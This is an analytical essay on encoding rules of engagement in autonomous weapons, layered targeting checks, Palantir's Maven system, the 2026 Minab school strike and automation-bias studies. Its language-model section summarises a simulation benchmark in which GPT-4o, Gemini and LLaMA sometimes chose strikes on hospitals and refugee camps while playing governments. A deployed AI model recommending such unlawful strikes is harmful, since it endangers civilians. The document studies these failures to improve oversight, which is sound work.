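The US directive on autonomous weapons, quoted in Scharre (2023), requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to follow the applicable rules of engagement. Because the duty falls on people, someone has to turn the rules into settings before launch. Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests programming a permitted zone, a list of tasks, time limits and advance permission to attack particular targets. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes similar limits as ways for commanders to exercise control.

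The table applies these ideas to the drone unit. Software can enforce the first four rules, though imperfectly, but it has no reliable way to apply the last three.

| Rule | What software could do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only on a stated stretch of road | Compare the drone's position with stored coordinates | False satellite signals make the drone miscalculate its position |
| Attack only between 22:00 and 02:00 | Check a clock | Families choose those hours to flee |
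| Attack only army trucks | Compare sensor readings with a target profile | Some civilians drive the same make |
| Make no more than two attacks | Count them | Two drones that have lost contact each make two |
| Attack vehicles that show hostile intent | Detect speed, direction or a visible weapon | The same movements can have innocent reasons |
| Spare soldiers who surrender | Look for raised hands or a white flag | Soldiers surrender in ways nobody listed, or inside a truck |
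| Forbid disproportionate attacks | Estimate how many people are nearby | No measurement settles how many deaths a military gain could justify |

Limits on time and area do not make an attack lawful, but they stop the drone from attacking in circumstances that the commander did not consider, so the commander has fewer situations to foresee. The drafter's main task is to choose limits under which the weapon should never have to apply the last three rules. For example, if a road is closed to civilians and the closure holds, the weapon should not have to judge how many civilian deaths would be excessive. If the unit cannot arrange such conditions, the rules should require the drone to refer each target to a person.

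Rules of engagement can also replace a judgement with a numerical limit. An army can program a drone to reject any target with more than two people nearby who might be civilians. The limit can supplement a person's decision about whether the attack is justified, but it doesn't test proportionality, because one death may be excessive if the target is an empty supply truck.

Vestner also suggests rules that set how much autonomy a system has in each phase of an operation and require it to report unexpected events. Some researchers have proposed that AI choose which rules to apply according to its surroundings. This would be much riskier than giving it fixed settings. If a drone could decide that it had moved from a guarded border to an open battlefield, it could give itself permission to attack.

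The limits that programmers must enter into an autonomous weapon may be spread across several documents, with the boundaries of an operation in the operation order, the list of protected sites in a targeting directive, and the permission to attack in the rules of engagement. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* advises drafters to leave tactics and weapon-safety procedures out of the rules, and warns that prescribing tactics there would limit flexibility. Soldiers can follow several documents, but a drone follows only the settings in its software, so an army would do better to collect every limit for an autonomous weapon in one file, which a commander and a lawyer could check before launch.

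### What a smaller area achieves

Even a simple limit on a weapon's search area can greatly reduce the danger to civilians. In an example with invented figures, the recognition software in a loitering munition flags 90% of military vehicles and 1% of civilian ones. If the search area contains 5 military vehicles and 200 civilian ones, the software flags an average of 4.5 military vehicles and 2 civilian ones. About 31% of the flagged vehicles (2 of 6.5) are therefore civilian, even though the software classifies 99% of civilian vehicles correctly.

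The commander then restricts the munition to a side road used mainly by the army, where it encounters the same 5 military vehicles but only 10 civilian ones. On average, it flags 4.5 military vehicles and 0.1 civilian ones, so about 2% of the flagged vehicles are civilian. If the munition attacks one flagged vehicle at random, the chance that it is civilian falls from roughly 3 in 10 to 1 in 50, with no change to the software.

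The commander gets this result by choosing a place where military vehicles make up a larger share of the traffic. Halving the original area would leave 100 civilian vehicles and 2.5 military ones if both were spread evenly. The munition would then flag 3.25 vehicles, of which 1 would be civilian, which is still 31%. A time limit works the same way. Restricting use to night, for example, helps if civilians stay off the road then and the army keeps using it.

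The commander also has to be right about where the enemy will be. If all five military vehicles take another route, any vehicle that the munition flags on the side road is civilian. With ten civilian vehicles there, the munition has a nearly 10% chance of flagging at least one. The rules could reduce this risk by allowing a launch only after a scout or another drone has seen the convoy turn onto the side road, and by ending the search a few minutes later.

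Requiring a second means of identification would also help. Suppose the original munition, in its original area, attacks only if a thermal sensor also identifies the target as military. If the sensor confirms 90% of the correctly flagged military vehicles but only 10% of the wrongly flagged civilian ones, about 5% of the vehicles that pass both checks are civilian (0.2 of 4.25). But this assumes the sensor does not repeat the camera's errors, and both could well be wrong about a farmer's truck of the same make as the army's.

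### Language models and legal limits

Large language models pose a different problem, because armed forces want them to help plan operations as well as recognise vehicles. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project announced in 2025, is meant to use them to help draft plans and compare courses of action. A planner could give such a model the rules of engagement in ordinary language. It would be useful to know whether the model stays within the law when it has a choice.

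*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1, in a simulated air conflict. In each run, one model played the governments of six fictional countries for 14 turns. Each government could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, with five each on military targets, civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

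| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average civilian-target strikes per run | Average dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |

All three models sometimes attacked targets that were plainly civilian. Gemini chose such strikes significantly less often than LLaMA, but the other differences between models could have been due to chance. Region had little effect on how often the models chose these strikes. The expected harm from the models' strikes also grew as the conflict went on. Drinkall assigned each civilian or dual-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths, based on past attacks, and the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

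With six governments each taking up to three actions a turn for 14 turns, a run could contain up to 252 actions. If a program chose all of them at random, about 42 would be strikes on civilian targets. Even LLaMA made fewer than four such strikes. The models therefore avoided most unlawful strikes, but not reliably enough for a task in which one strike on a hospital would be a disaster.

Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the casualty figures are rough. The benchmark also had no human comparison group. It measured which targets the models chose when they played a government, not whether they followed detailed rules of engagement. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and no repeat of the benchmark on newer ones appears to have been published. The results are therefore better evidence of how such systems can fail than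 of how often current ones would.

In another 2025 test, Mavi and colleagues gave models openly unlawful attack orders and measured how often they refused. Drinkall argues that refusals are not enough, because a model that rejects an order to bomb a hospital might still recommend a doubtful strike on a power station. Separate software could have blocked every civilian strike in the simulation, because the list named the targets as hospitals or refugee camps. But in war, a hospital may appear in the records as a barracks, and neither the model nor the software would necessarily detect the mistake.

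### Secrecy, ambiguity and deception

Armies have a sound military reason to keep these rules secret. If enemy soldiers knew that the drone never attacked within 500 metres of a school, they could park beside one. They might still discover the limit by watching where the drone held its fire. A limit is easier to infer from a machine, which applies it the same way each time, than from soldiers, whose interpretations vary. An enemy could also fake a surrender if it learned which gestures made the drone turn away. The law forbids such tricks, but an army still has to decide whether to accept the risk or remove a protection needed by soldiers who are really surrendering.

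When rules of engagement are secret, outsiders cannot tell what limits a government has imposed on its weapons. The Pentagon released 140 pages of the standing rules, with parts withheld, only after a freedom-of-information request. If a drone kills a family, investigators may not learn whether it broke its rules or followed bad ones. A government could publish the general types of limit it imposes on autonomous weapons without revealing the coordinates or times of any mission.

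Ambiguity is harder to avoid. Soldiers need short rules that they can remember under stress, and the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* advises commanders to use ordinary words and practise the rules in realistic scenarios. In one such scenario, role-players might approach a checkpoint calmly and then become violent. A phrase such as "avoid fire near inhabited buildings" works fairly well for trained soldiers, but a programmer must decide how near is too near and which database shows where people live. Those decisions can change the rule's effect, so the commander who issued it should see them. Officers can also test the programmed drone by putting it through the same scenarios as the troops and comparing the results.

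Rules also change during an operation. The US handbook recommends dating soldiers' summary cards, or printing them in a different colour whenever the rules change, so that nobody uses an old one. An autonomous drone's rules could also be dated, so that it could not launch once they had expired. But a drone already in the air will keep following the old rules if the enemy has jammed its link. A short flight limit reduces how long it can do so.

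Allies may have different rules for the same target. A partner's targeting system might recommend striking a truck when the partner's government permits the strike but the drone unit's government does not. The Cove proposes that an Australian legal officer ask whether Australian rules authorise the strike, whatever standard the partner's tool reflects. Cole and colleagues recommend a table comparing each country's permissions, which planners could prepare before the operation.

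### The American loosening of 2025 and 2026

Political leaders can change rules of engagement much faster than they can change a treaty or a weapon's design. In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed a news report that the administration had eased limits on air strikes and special-forces raids outside conventional battlefields. The change gave commanders more authority to approve attacks and widened the range of people they could target. In September he told senior officers at Quantico, Virginia, that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". In March 2026, early in the war against Iran, he said US forces were fighting without "stupid rules of engagement".

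Hegseth defends looser rules by arguing that restrictive ones hamper soldiers, and that an army that fights to win wastes less time and fewer lives. The argument has some force. Rules can be stricter than the law requires, and a soldier who must call headquarters before firing may be killed while waiting for permission. An enemy can also exploit restrictions by hiding among civilians. But Hegseth's statements do not show which restrictions caused soldiers' deaths, or how many civilians the same restrictions protected. The new rules are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the administration removed needless delays or useful safeguards. The law of armed conflict applies in either case.

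These statements were about American forces in general, not autonomous weapons in particular, but looser rules would affect people and autonomous weapons differently. If commanders remove a restriction on pilots, a pilot who sees children beside a truck can still hold fire. If they remove the same restriction from an autonomous drone's settings, the drone attacks whenever the remaining conditions are met. In the illustrative case, using the munition across the whole area again, instead of only on the side road, would raise the civilian share of flagged vehicles from 2% to 31% without any change to the weapon itself.

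Such a change could also invalidate earlier approvals. Lawyers' approval to use the drone on a side road does not cover a busy highway, and an American weapon might need a new senior review. To avoid loosening the limits on autonomous weapons by accident, a government can put them in a separate rule that only the defence minister can change. Relaxing the rules for pilots would then not change the drone's settings.

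## Inspecting proposed targets in stages

Rules of engagement may allow a unit to attack ammunition depots, but someone has to establish that a particular building is one. Armed forces do this through a series of checks, nearly all of them before anyone launches a weapon. AI now does part of this work at several stages.

### One target, from proposal to assessment

Suppose the drone unit's headquarters wants to bomb a roadside warehouse that its records list as an ammunition depot. The headquarters follows American procedure, which is unusually well documented. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set it out in *Target Development Standards* (2016) and *JP 3-60* (2018), an edition of the US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in 2026. The doctrine divides targeting into a cycle of six phases, which Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* lists as the commander's objectives, target development,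 analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, execution and assessment. Most of the checks on what a target really is take place during target development.

An analyst opens an electronic folder on the warehouse and records its location, its function and the evidence for both. Another staff member reviews the folder and returns it with reasons if it falls short of the standard. This review can catch wrong coordinates or an unsourced claim. AI does much of its work at this stage. Software can search satellite images for army trucks at the loading doors, compare the site with other records, and propose the warehouse as a target before any analyst has considered it.

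Intelligence agencies may then vet the candidate, which means judging whether the folder describes it accurately. The standard American participants are the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. Each agency votes to concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain, and must explain any disagreement. For example, an imagery analyst might notice that the warehouse now has an ambulance bay. The agencies normally have ten working days to reply, or 48 hours for an urgent request. The 2016 standards recommend about 20 targets per session, so a command with 1,000 candidates would need about 50 sessions.

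Vetting is optional, and even a vote against a target does not bind the commander. The 2016 standards warned commanders that skipping vetting could significantly increase their risk, while the 2018 doctrine says that vetting every target would overload the agencies. Commanders are to request it for targets that they think are at high risk of being wrongly described or that may also have a civilian use. This is a reasonable way to ration experts, but it does little about errors that nobody suspects. A commander who is sure that the warehouse is a depot has no reason to request a vote on it.

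In American usage, target validation is a separate check on whether a proposed target meets the commander's objectives, the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. A legal adviser makes a recommendation and a senior officer decides. Staff validate a target once for planning and again before attack, because circumstances change. A lawyer might point out that a warehouse is too close to the border, or that it stopped being useful to the enemy when the front moved. But the lawyer works mainly from the target folder, so if the folder wrongly identifies a building as a depot, the legal advice will rest on that error.

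Staff also compare the warehouse with the no-strike list, which contains hospitals, schools, embassies and other places that the law or the rules of engagement protect. This check can catch a target that one office has proposed by mistake and another knows is protected, but it cannot help if nobody has recorded that the warehouse is now a clinic. Attacking a listed place is not always unlawful. Germany added a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), the alliance's targeting doctrine, to make clear that some places are listed only for policy reasons. A listed building can also lose its legal protection, for example if the enemy turns a school into a barracks.

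When planners choose a weapon, trained staff estimate how many civilians the attack might harm. They may recommend a smaller bomb, a different angle or a strike at night. Software can help match weapons to targets and rank the options. Staff are good at identifying danger to the houses next door, but much less good at identifying danger to civilians inside the target. If they believe that a warehouse holds only shells, they will expect hardly any civilian deaths from a bomb that lands exactly where they intend.

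The commander then approves a ranked list of targets. Some strikes need approval from the president or the defence secretary, for instance if they carry a high risk of civilian deaths or a diplomatic crisis. Senior officials can reject a strike that is lawful but unwise. A commander with several hundred targets to approve is unlikely to notice that one of them is a clinic, and will probably have to trust the earlier checks.

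Someone who identifies the target again just before weapon release can catch anything that has changed since planning. A pilot or drone operator can see patients arriving at the target, but a cruise missile flying to stored coordinates has nobody on board to notice them. Armies differ over when identification must happen. According to Italy's reservation to the NATO doctrine, identification always happens in the execution phase only when the targeting is dynamic, meaning that it deals with targets that appear during an operation. For a building chosen weeks earlier, staff may rely on an identification made during planning.

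After the strike, analysts assess whether the weapon hit the intended building, what damage it did, and how the strike affected the wider campaign. AI can compare images from before and after. The assessment comes too late to protect anyone in the clinic, but it can reveal a faulty record before it leads to another attack.

### The Maven Smart System

The main American software for this work is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 and Google left the following year after its employees protested. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how the software works. Maven displays information on a single map that staff used to gather from eight or nine separate systems. In 2024, the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew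 on 179 data sources. Computer-vision programs mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and people can check the labels. The software then ranks the available aircraft or missiles by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike, and a user can order the attack from the same screen.

According to Defense One (2026), Maven's three functions are generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage. Maven can draw on the DIA's databases and on public sources such as social media. A large language model, so far Anthropic's Claude, summarises documents and looks for patterns in thousands of detections. Claude seems to be a non-essential addition, since Maven was already combining data and assessing damage before such models existed.

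AI has made targeting much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000.

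CSIS argues that this speed need not make the analysis less rigorous. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, has said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. If software does the collecting, people have more time to check. But an army can also spend the saved time on more targets. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that forces mainly use these systems to produce as many high-value targets as possible. There is little evidence on outcomes. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after Maven was introduced, though that alone does not prove that the software was the cause.

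### The arithmetic of layered checks

Several checks in a row can catch nearly all wrong targets if the checks fail independently. For example, staff might propose 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong, and put every target through three checks, each of which would catch 80% of the wrong targets on its own. If the checks fail independently, an average of 10 wrong targets pass the first check, 2 pass the second and 0.4 pass the third (50 × 0.2³), so the army would approve about two wrong targets for every five such lists. More would get through if the checks tended to miss the same targets.

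Now suppose that 15 of the 50 errors come from wrong entries in a database that all three checks rely on. Each reviewer finds that the proposal matches the wrong entry, so all 15 get through. The checks still work on the other 35, of which about 0.3 get through. Because of this common-cause failure, the army approves about 15 wrong targets instead of 0.4, even though every reviewer is as careful as before.

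The checks can also reject valid targets. If each of the three rejects 5% of the valid targets that reach it, together they remove about 135 of the 950 and leave about 815 (950 × 0.95³). Commanders notice these losses, since some of the rejected targets may be guns that are firing at their troops. They have less reason to notice when a reviewer removes a school from the list, because the news doesn't report a strike that was prevented. This creates pressure to relax the checks.

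The table compares five arrangements, using the same invented rates.

| Arrangement | Wrong targets approved | Valid targets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Three checks, all errors independent | 0.4 | 135 |
| Three checks, 15 errors in a shared database | 15.3 | 135 |
| Two checks, same shared database | 16.4 | 93 |
| Four checks, same shared database | 15.1 | 176 |
| Three checks on the shared database and one on a separate source | 3.1 | 176 |

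A commander who drops one of three checks that use the shared database regains about 43 valid targets and approves only about one more wrong one, so dropping it could easily look worthwhile. Adding a fourth check that uses the same database is a bad choice, because it loses 41 more valid targets and stops almost no errors. A fourth check that uses a separate source also loses 41 valid targets, but it reduces the number of wrong targets approved from about 15 to 3.

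Haste also makes each check less reliable. If time pressure lowers each check's success rate from 80% to 50%, even three fully independent checks let through about 6 of the 50 wrong targets.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Just Security counted three strikes. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and the second strike hit that room. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) put the number of children killed at 123. The school stood next to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The compound was a lawful target, and the school building had once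 been part of it.

Little about the cause has been officially confirmed. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released the findings of a Pentagon investigation. By late September the military had still not acknowledged responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. President Trump, who at first blamed Iran, said in July that old intelligence or a mistake could have been the cause, but he doubted any report could be conclusive. Lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a report to Central Command in April. The account below comes mostly from unnamed officials, satellite images and journalists' reporting, and a published investigation could correct it.

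#### The record

The building became a school, physically separate from the base, between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the school's separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. But the DIA continued to list the building as part of the base.

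An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, according to a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times carried in June and The Decoder summarised in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst used a digital tool that had no connection to the official target database, and the note never reached the commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

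That database, the Modernized Integrated Database, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The DIA's priorities may also have contributed, since a low-priority record may go a long time without another review. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Iran's navy had not historically been a main concern of the agency, which paid more attention to Iranian missiles and to China and North Korea.

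#### Development, vetting and the warnings

Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from the outdated information, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore's CNN report on the investigation's first findings. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked the intelligence agencies to vet this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

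Another safeguard was meant to deal with this kind of error. The 2016 standards require each command to set an age limit for the intelligence behind its targets. Once the intelligence on a target passes that limit, staff must notify the officer responsible for validation and remove the target from the list. The target should then be vetted and validated again before anyone puts it back.

CNN reported in July that warnings of this kind did appear. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* recounts that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling users to recheck old intelligence. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites two sources who said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. If this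 is right, at least one check correctly flagged the information as too old to trust, but commanders overrode it. The check could not have shown that the building was a school.

#### The later checks

The no-strike list, the legal review and the estimate of civilian harm could all have failed because staff had not identified the building as a school. Military experts told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that staff would have taken it off the target list if they had. Just Security notes that a lawyer working from the DIA's classification would not have found the mistake, and that staff who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility might have expected very few civilian deaths. The public accounts do not establish what estimate they made, or whether the school was on the no-strike list.

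Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had seen anything odd, they would commonly have requested a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone requested one. A reviewer who saw only a current image of buildings inside what the record called a naval base might have found nothing odd. A source outside the military system could have identified the school, which had been online for years and appeared in a set of Iranian business listings.

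Specialists in civilian protection might have made that search, but the administration had cut their numbers. ProPublica reported in March that in 2025 officials had also sidelined a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian deaths that was close to being put into practice. Experts told ProPublica that, as a result, US military plans faced limited scrutiny before attacks. Nobody has shown that these specialists would have reviewed this target, but the cuts removed people whose main job was to ask who was in a building, while most of the staff were trying to produce targets.

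It is also unknown whether anyone looked at the result of the first missile before the others arrived. If the missiles flew to stored coordinates in quick succession, there may have been no realistic chance to stop them.

#### The assessment afterwards

Analysts completed the first two stages of damage assessment within a week, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. But as of early July, nobody had ordered the standard third stage, in which the DIA usually examines all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace this stage because other agencies had been involved in the strike. But Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead at the same time. They also said Central Command restricted the investigation's interviews to a handful of officers.

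Investigators have good reasons to keep testimony confidential when their findings may lead to punishment. But US forces were still using the same databases to choose bombing targets in Iran, so other targeting staff needed to know quickly which records were unreliable, even if it took a year to establish who was to blame.

#### Legal responsibility

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security reached a similar view, because the building was fixed and public satellite images showed its civilian use. It considered a war crimes conviction unlikely, since that would require proof of intent, and suggested that dereliction of duty under US military law was a more realistic charge.

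According to Just Security, it would be hard to hold commanders criminally responsible for their subordinates' actions unless the commanders had received a specific warning. CNN later reported that there had been warnings, but they were apparently about the age of the intelligence, not about a school. Those warnings would probably strengthen a case for negligence more than a case for a war crime.

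### Human error or overreliance on AI

In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike and described it as the sort of human error that happens in war. Albergotti's sources agreed. The compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Analysts missed both changes in satellite images and information freely available online. Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, because it can search far more material than a person.

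The error in the record is years older than the use of Maven in this war, which supports this reading. Such mistakes can also happen without AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had relied on an outdated map. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

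In *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Natali Gbele argues that the official explanation, "human error", is too narrow when software has selected and arranged the information on which people act. A system that combines data quickly can also spread an old mistake quickly, and automation bias may discourage staff from questioning it. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven took in the DIA's wrong label and made it look more reliable than it was. Gbele concludes that the legal duty to verify a target should include checking the system that helped identify it.

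Later reporting gave this reading more support. According to Outlook India, the Pentagon investigation found that AI-assisted targeting and outdated intelligence had both contributed to the strike. Staff may have relied on Maven to flag stale data and taken the absence of a flag to mean the data was current. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing a September Bloomberg report, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software after the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that it could not do this adequately in February.

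Too much trust in the machine does not easily explain CNN's account, in which the platform displayed warnings and commanders bypassed them. Commanders may have trusted its list of targets and ignored its warnings about them, but that would be a failure of command as much as of software. Accounts also differ on how large a role AI played in choosing the targets. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets, and the Pentagon maintains that Maven neither selects nor removes them by itself.

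The two readings are compatible if people created the error and AI increased the number of strikes beyond what people could verify. AI was decisive if Central Command would have used the extra time to verify the compound again had it been able to strike only 100 targets that day, but whether it would have is still unknown. The Belgrade case suggests that it might not have. But commanders reportedly ignored the warnings because they needed many targets quickly, and Maven had made it possible to attack so many.

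The remedy depends on what went wrong. If analysts simply missed public information, more AI could help by searching for it. If people could not keep up, faster software would make the problem worse unless the army also hired more reviewers or attacked fewer targets.

### Independent sources

The arithmetic is a reason to prefer checks that do not use the target database at all. Before a strike on the warehouse, a reviewer could examine a recent satellite image, commercial maps and business listings without first seeing the military's label, since a reviewer who has been told that the building is a depot will tend to see one. Software could compare the same kinds of sources with the military's labels for thousands of buildings overnight and send any disagreement to a person.

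Central Command has moved in this direction by adding more public information to its process. The enemy can exploit this, since anyone can easily label a real depot as a school on an online map. A disagreement between sources should therefore lead to a closer look rather than automatic removal from the list. Sources may also be less independent than they appear. Two commercial maps that copied the same old government survey would agree with each other and still be wrong.

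Errors found during inspection must also be corrected in the underlying records. Maven still cannot correct the military's main databases, so a mistake it flags today could reappear on next month's target list. An analyst who finds a discrepancy, as one did in 2019, should be able to put the record on hold immediately, with the hold visible to every command. Connecting the databases would help corrections spread, but it would also let errors spread. An army should therefore share warnings across its databases while keeping at least one source of evidence separate.

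### Expiry dates on data

The United States already had a rule on the age of intelligence, but commanders could reportedly click past it. An expiry date would be more effective if it locked the target, so that nobody could send its coordinates to a weapon until someone had checked it again. Commanders would need a way to override the lock in an emergency, but they could be required to unlock one target at a time and to give a written reason and the name of the officer responsible. This would make it tedious to override hundreds of locks on the eve of a war.

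The date must refer to the last time somebody verified what the building was. Otherwise an analyst who corrected a spelling mistake could make a ten-year-old observation look new. The right age limit depends on the target, because the contents of a warehouse can change in a day while a dam will still be there next year with the same function. The images used for Minab were reportedly seven years old, so even a very long limit would have stopped the strike until someone looked again.

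### Planted errors

Planted errors could show whether an officer is really in control, and they can also measure how well a series of checks works. Airport security staff face similar tests with fake weapons. If reviewers reject 16 of 20 planted targets, the best estimate of their success rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. If they reject 160 of 200, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%.

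If testers plant an error only in the proposal, a reviewer can catch it by checking the database, and the test will make reviewers look more reliable than they are. To find common-cause failures, testers also have to plant some errors in a copy of the database, for example by listing a known clinic as a depot, so that only a reviewer who consulted another source would notice. Every planted target must carry a hidden lock that prevents anyone from attacking it, and testers have to remove all the false entries afterwards. It would be safest to do most of this in exercises, although staff who know they are in an exercise may be more careful than usual.

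### A minimum review time

An army could also require each reviewer to spend a minimum time on a target. At 30 minutes each, one check of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. That is 21 people working around the clock for a day, or 13 people working eight hours a day for five days. Either is a small number of people for a force that sends thousands to war.

The delay would have mattered little for fixed buildings at the start of the Iran war, because the United States and Israel chose the day it began and could have checked the list the week before. Delay matters much more once fighting has started, when an ammunition truck may disappear within five minutes. The minimum delay would have to be shorter for moving targets, with tighter limits on where forces could attack them.

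Reviewers can also wait out a minimum review time without reviewing anything. Someone with 40 folders to clear may open one, answer messages for half an hour and then approve it. The army would therefore still need to plant errors in some folders to find out whether reviewers were checking them.

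## Making human approval a real decision

Once staff have checked a target, an officer has to approve the attack. The officer can do this without making a real decision, yet governments cite the approval as evidence that people are in control. One Israeli officer who worked with the Lavender system in Gaza described approving strikes this way.

### What the approving officer needs

When software marks a truck as a target, the drone unit's officer needs time to examine the evidence. A few seconds may be enough to check a tank in open desert, but not a man whom software has linked to a militant group through his phone records. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that Israeli analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation in Gaza.

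Extra time helps an officer little without evidence that does not come from the machine. An officer who sees only the marked image and a score of 92% can only accept the score or guess. A scout's report or an intercepted call might give the officer a reason to disagree. The officer also needs to know which findings came from software. The Post's sources said that reports to senior Israeli commanders did not show this, and one former official doubted that the people preparing the reports always knew.

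A competent reviewer knows both the subject and the software's weaknesses. An internal Israeli audit found that some programs for processing Arabic misunderstood key slang. A fluent analyst could catch such mistakes, but the intelligence unit that championed the technology had cut its Arabic specialists.

The officer must also be able to refuse without penalty. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, cites five officers who said the army encouraged many intelligence staff to propose a certain number of targets each day. Under a quota, somebody has to replace every target the officer refuses. An army can protect officers who refuse by keeping target counts out of performance reviews. It can also let the officer answer "not yet", which sends the target back for more evidence.

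### How readily people accept a machine's mistakes

Most early experiments on automation bias used small samples, often of pilots. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults on a military task, about 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from an aircraft's features whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they saw ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds each, with some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI program then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

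People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to trust AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

A changed answer is a crude sign of bias, because someone who switches may be correcting a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The survey also dates from 2022, before chatbots made AI familiar to most people.

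Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | West Point cadets | Young public |
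|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier AI rounds in which the person switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer when told the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when told the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. They also considered how thoroughly an adviser, human or program, had been tested, while young members of the public made almost no distinction.

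The reason the cadets did better is less clear. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this may have helped, but they could not separate its effect from other differences. The cadets were much better at the task, although their advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. They also answered three years later than the public and were volunteers, about 45% of those invited. The study did not test officers who were tired from reviewing many targets in a day.

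The experiment by Kahn and colleagues also covered only one form of automation bias. It could not test another form, in which people overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning, as staff may have done before the Minab strike.

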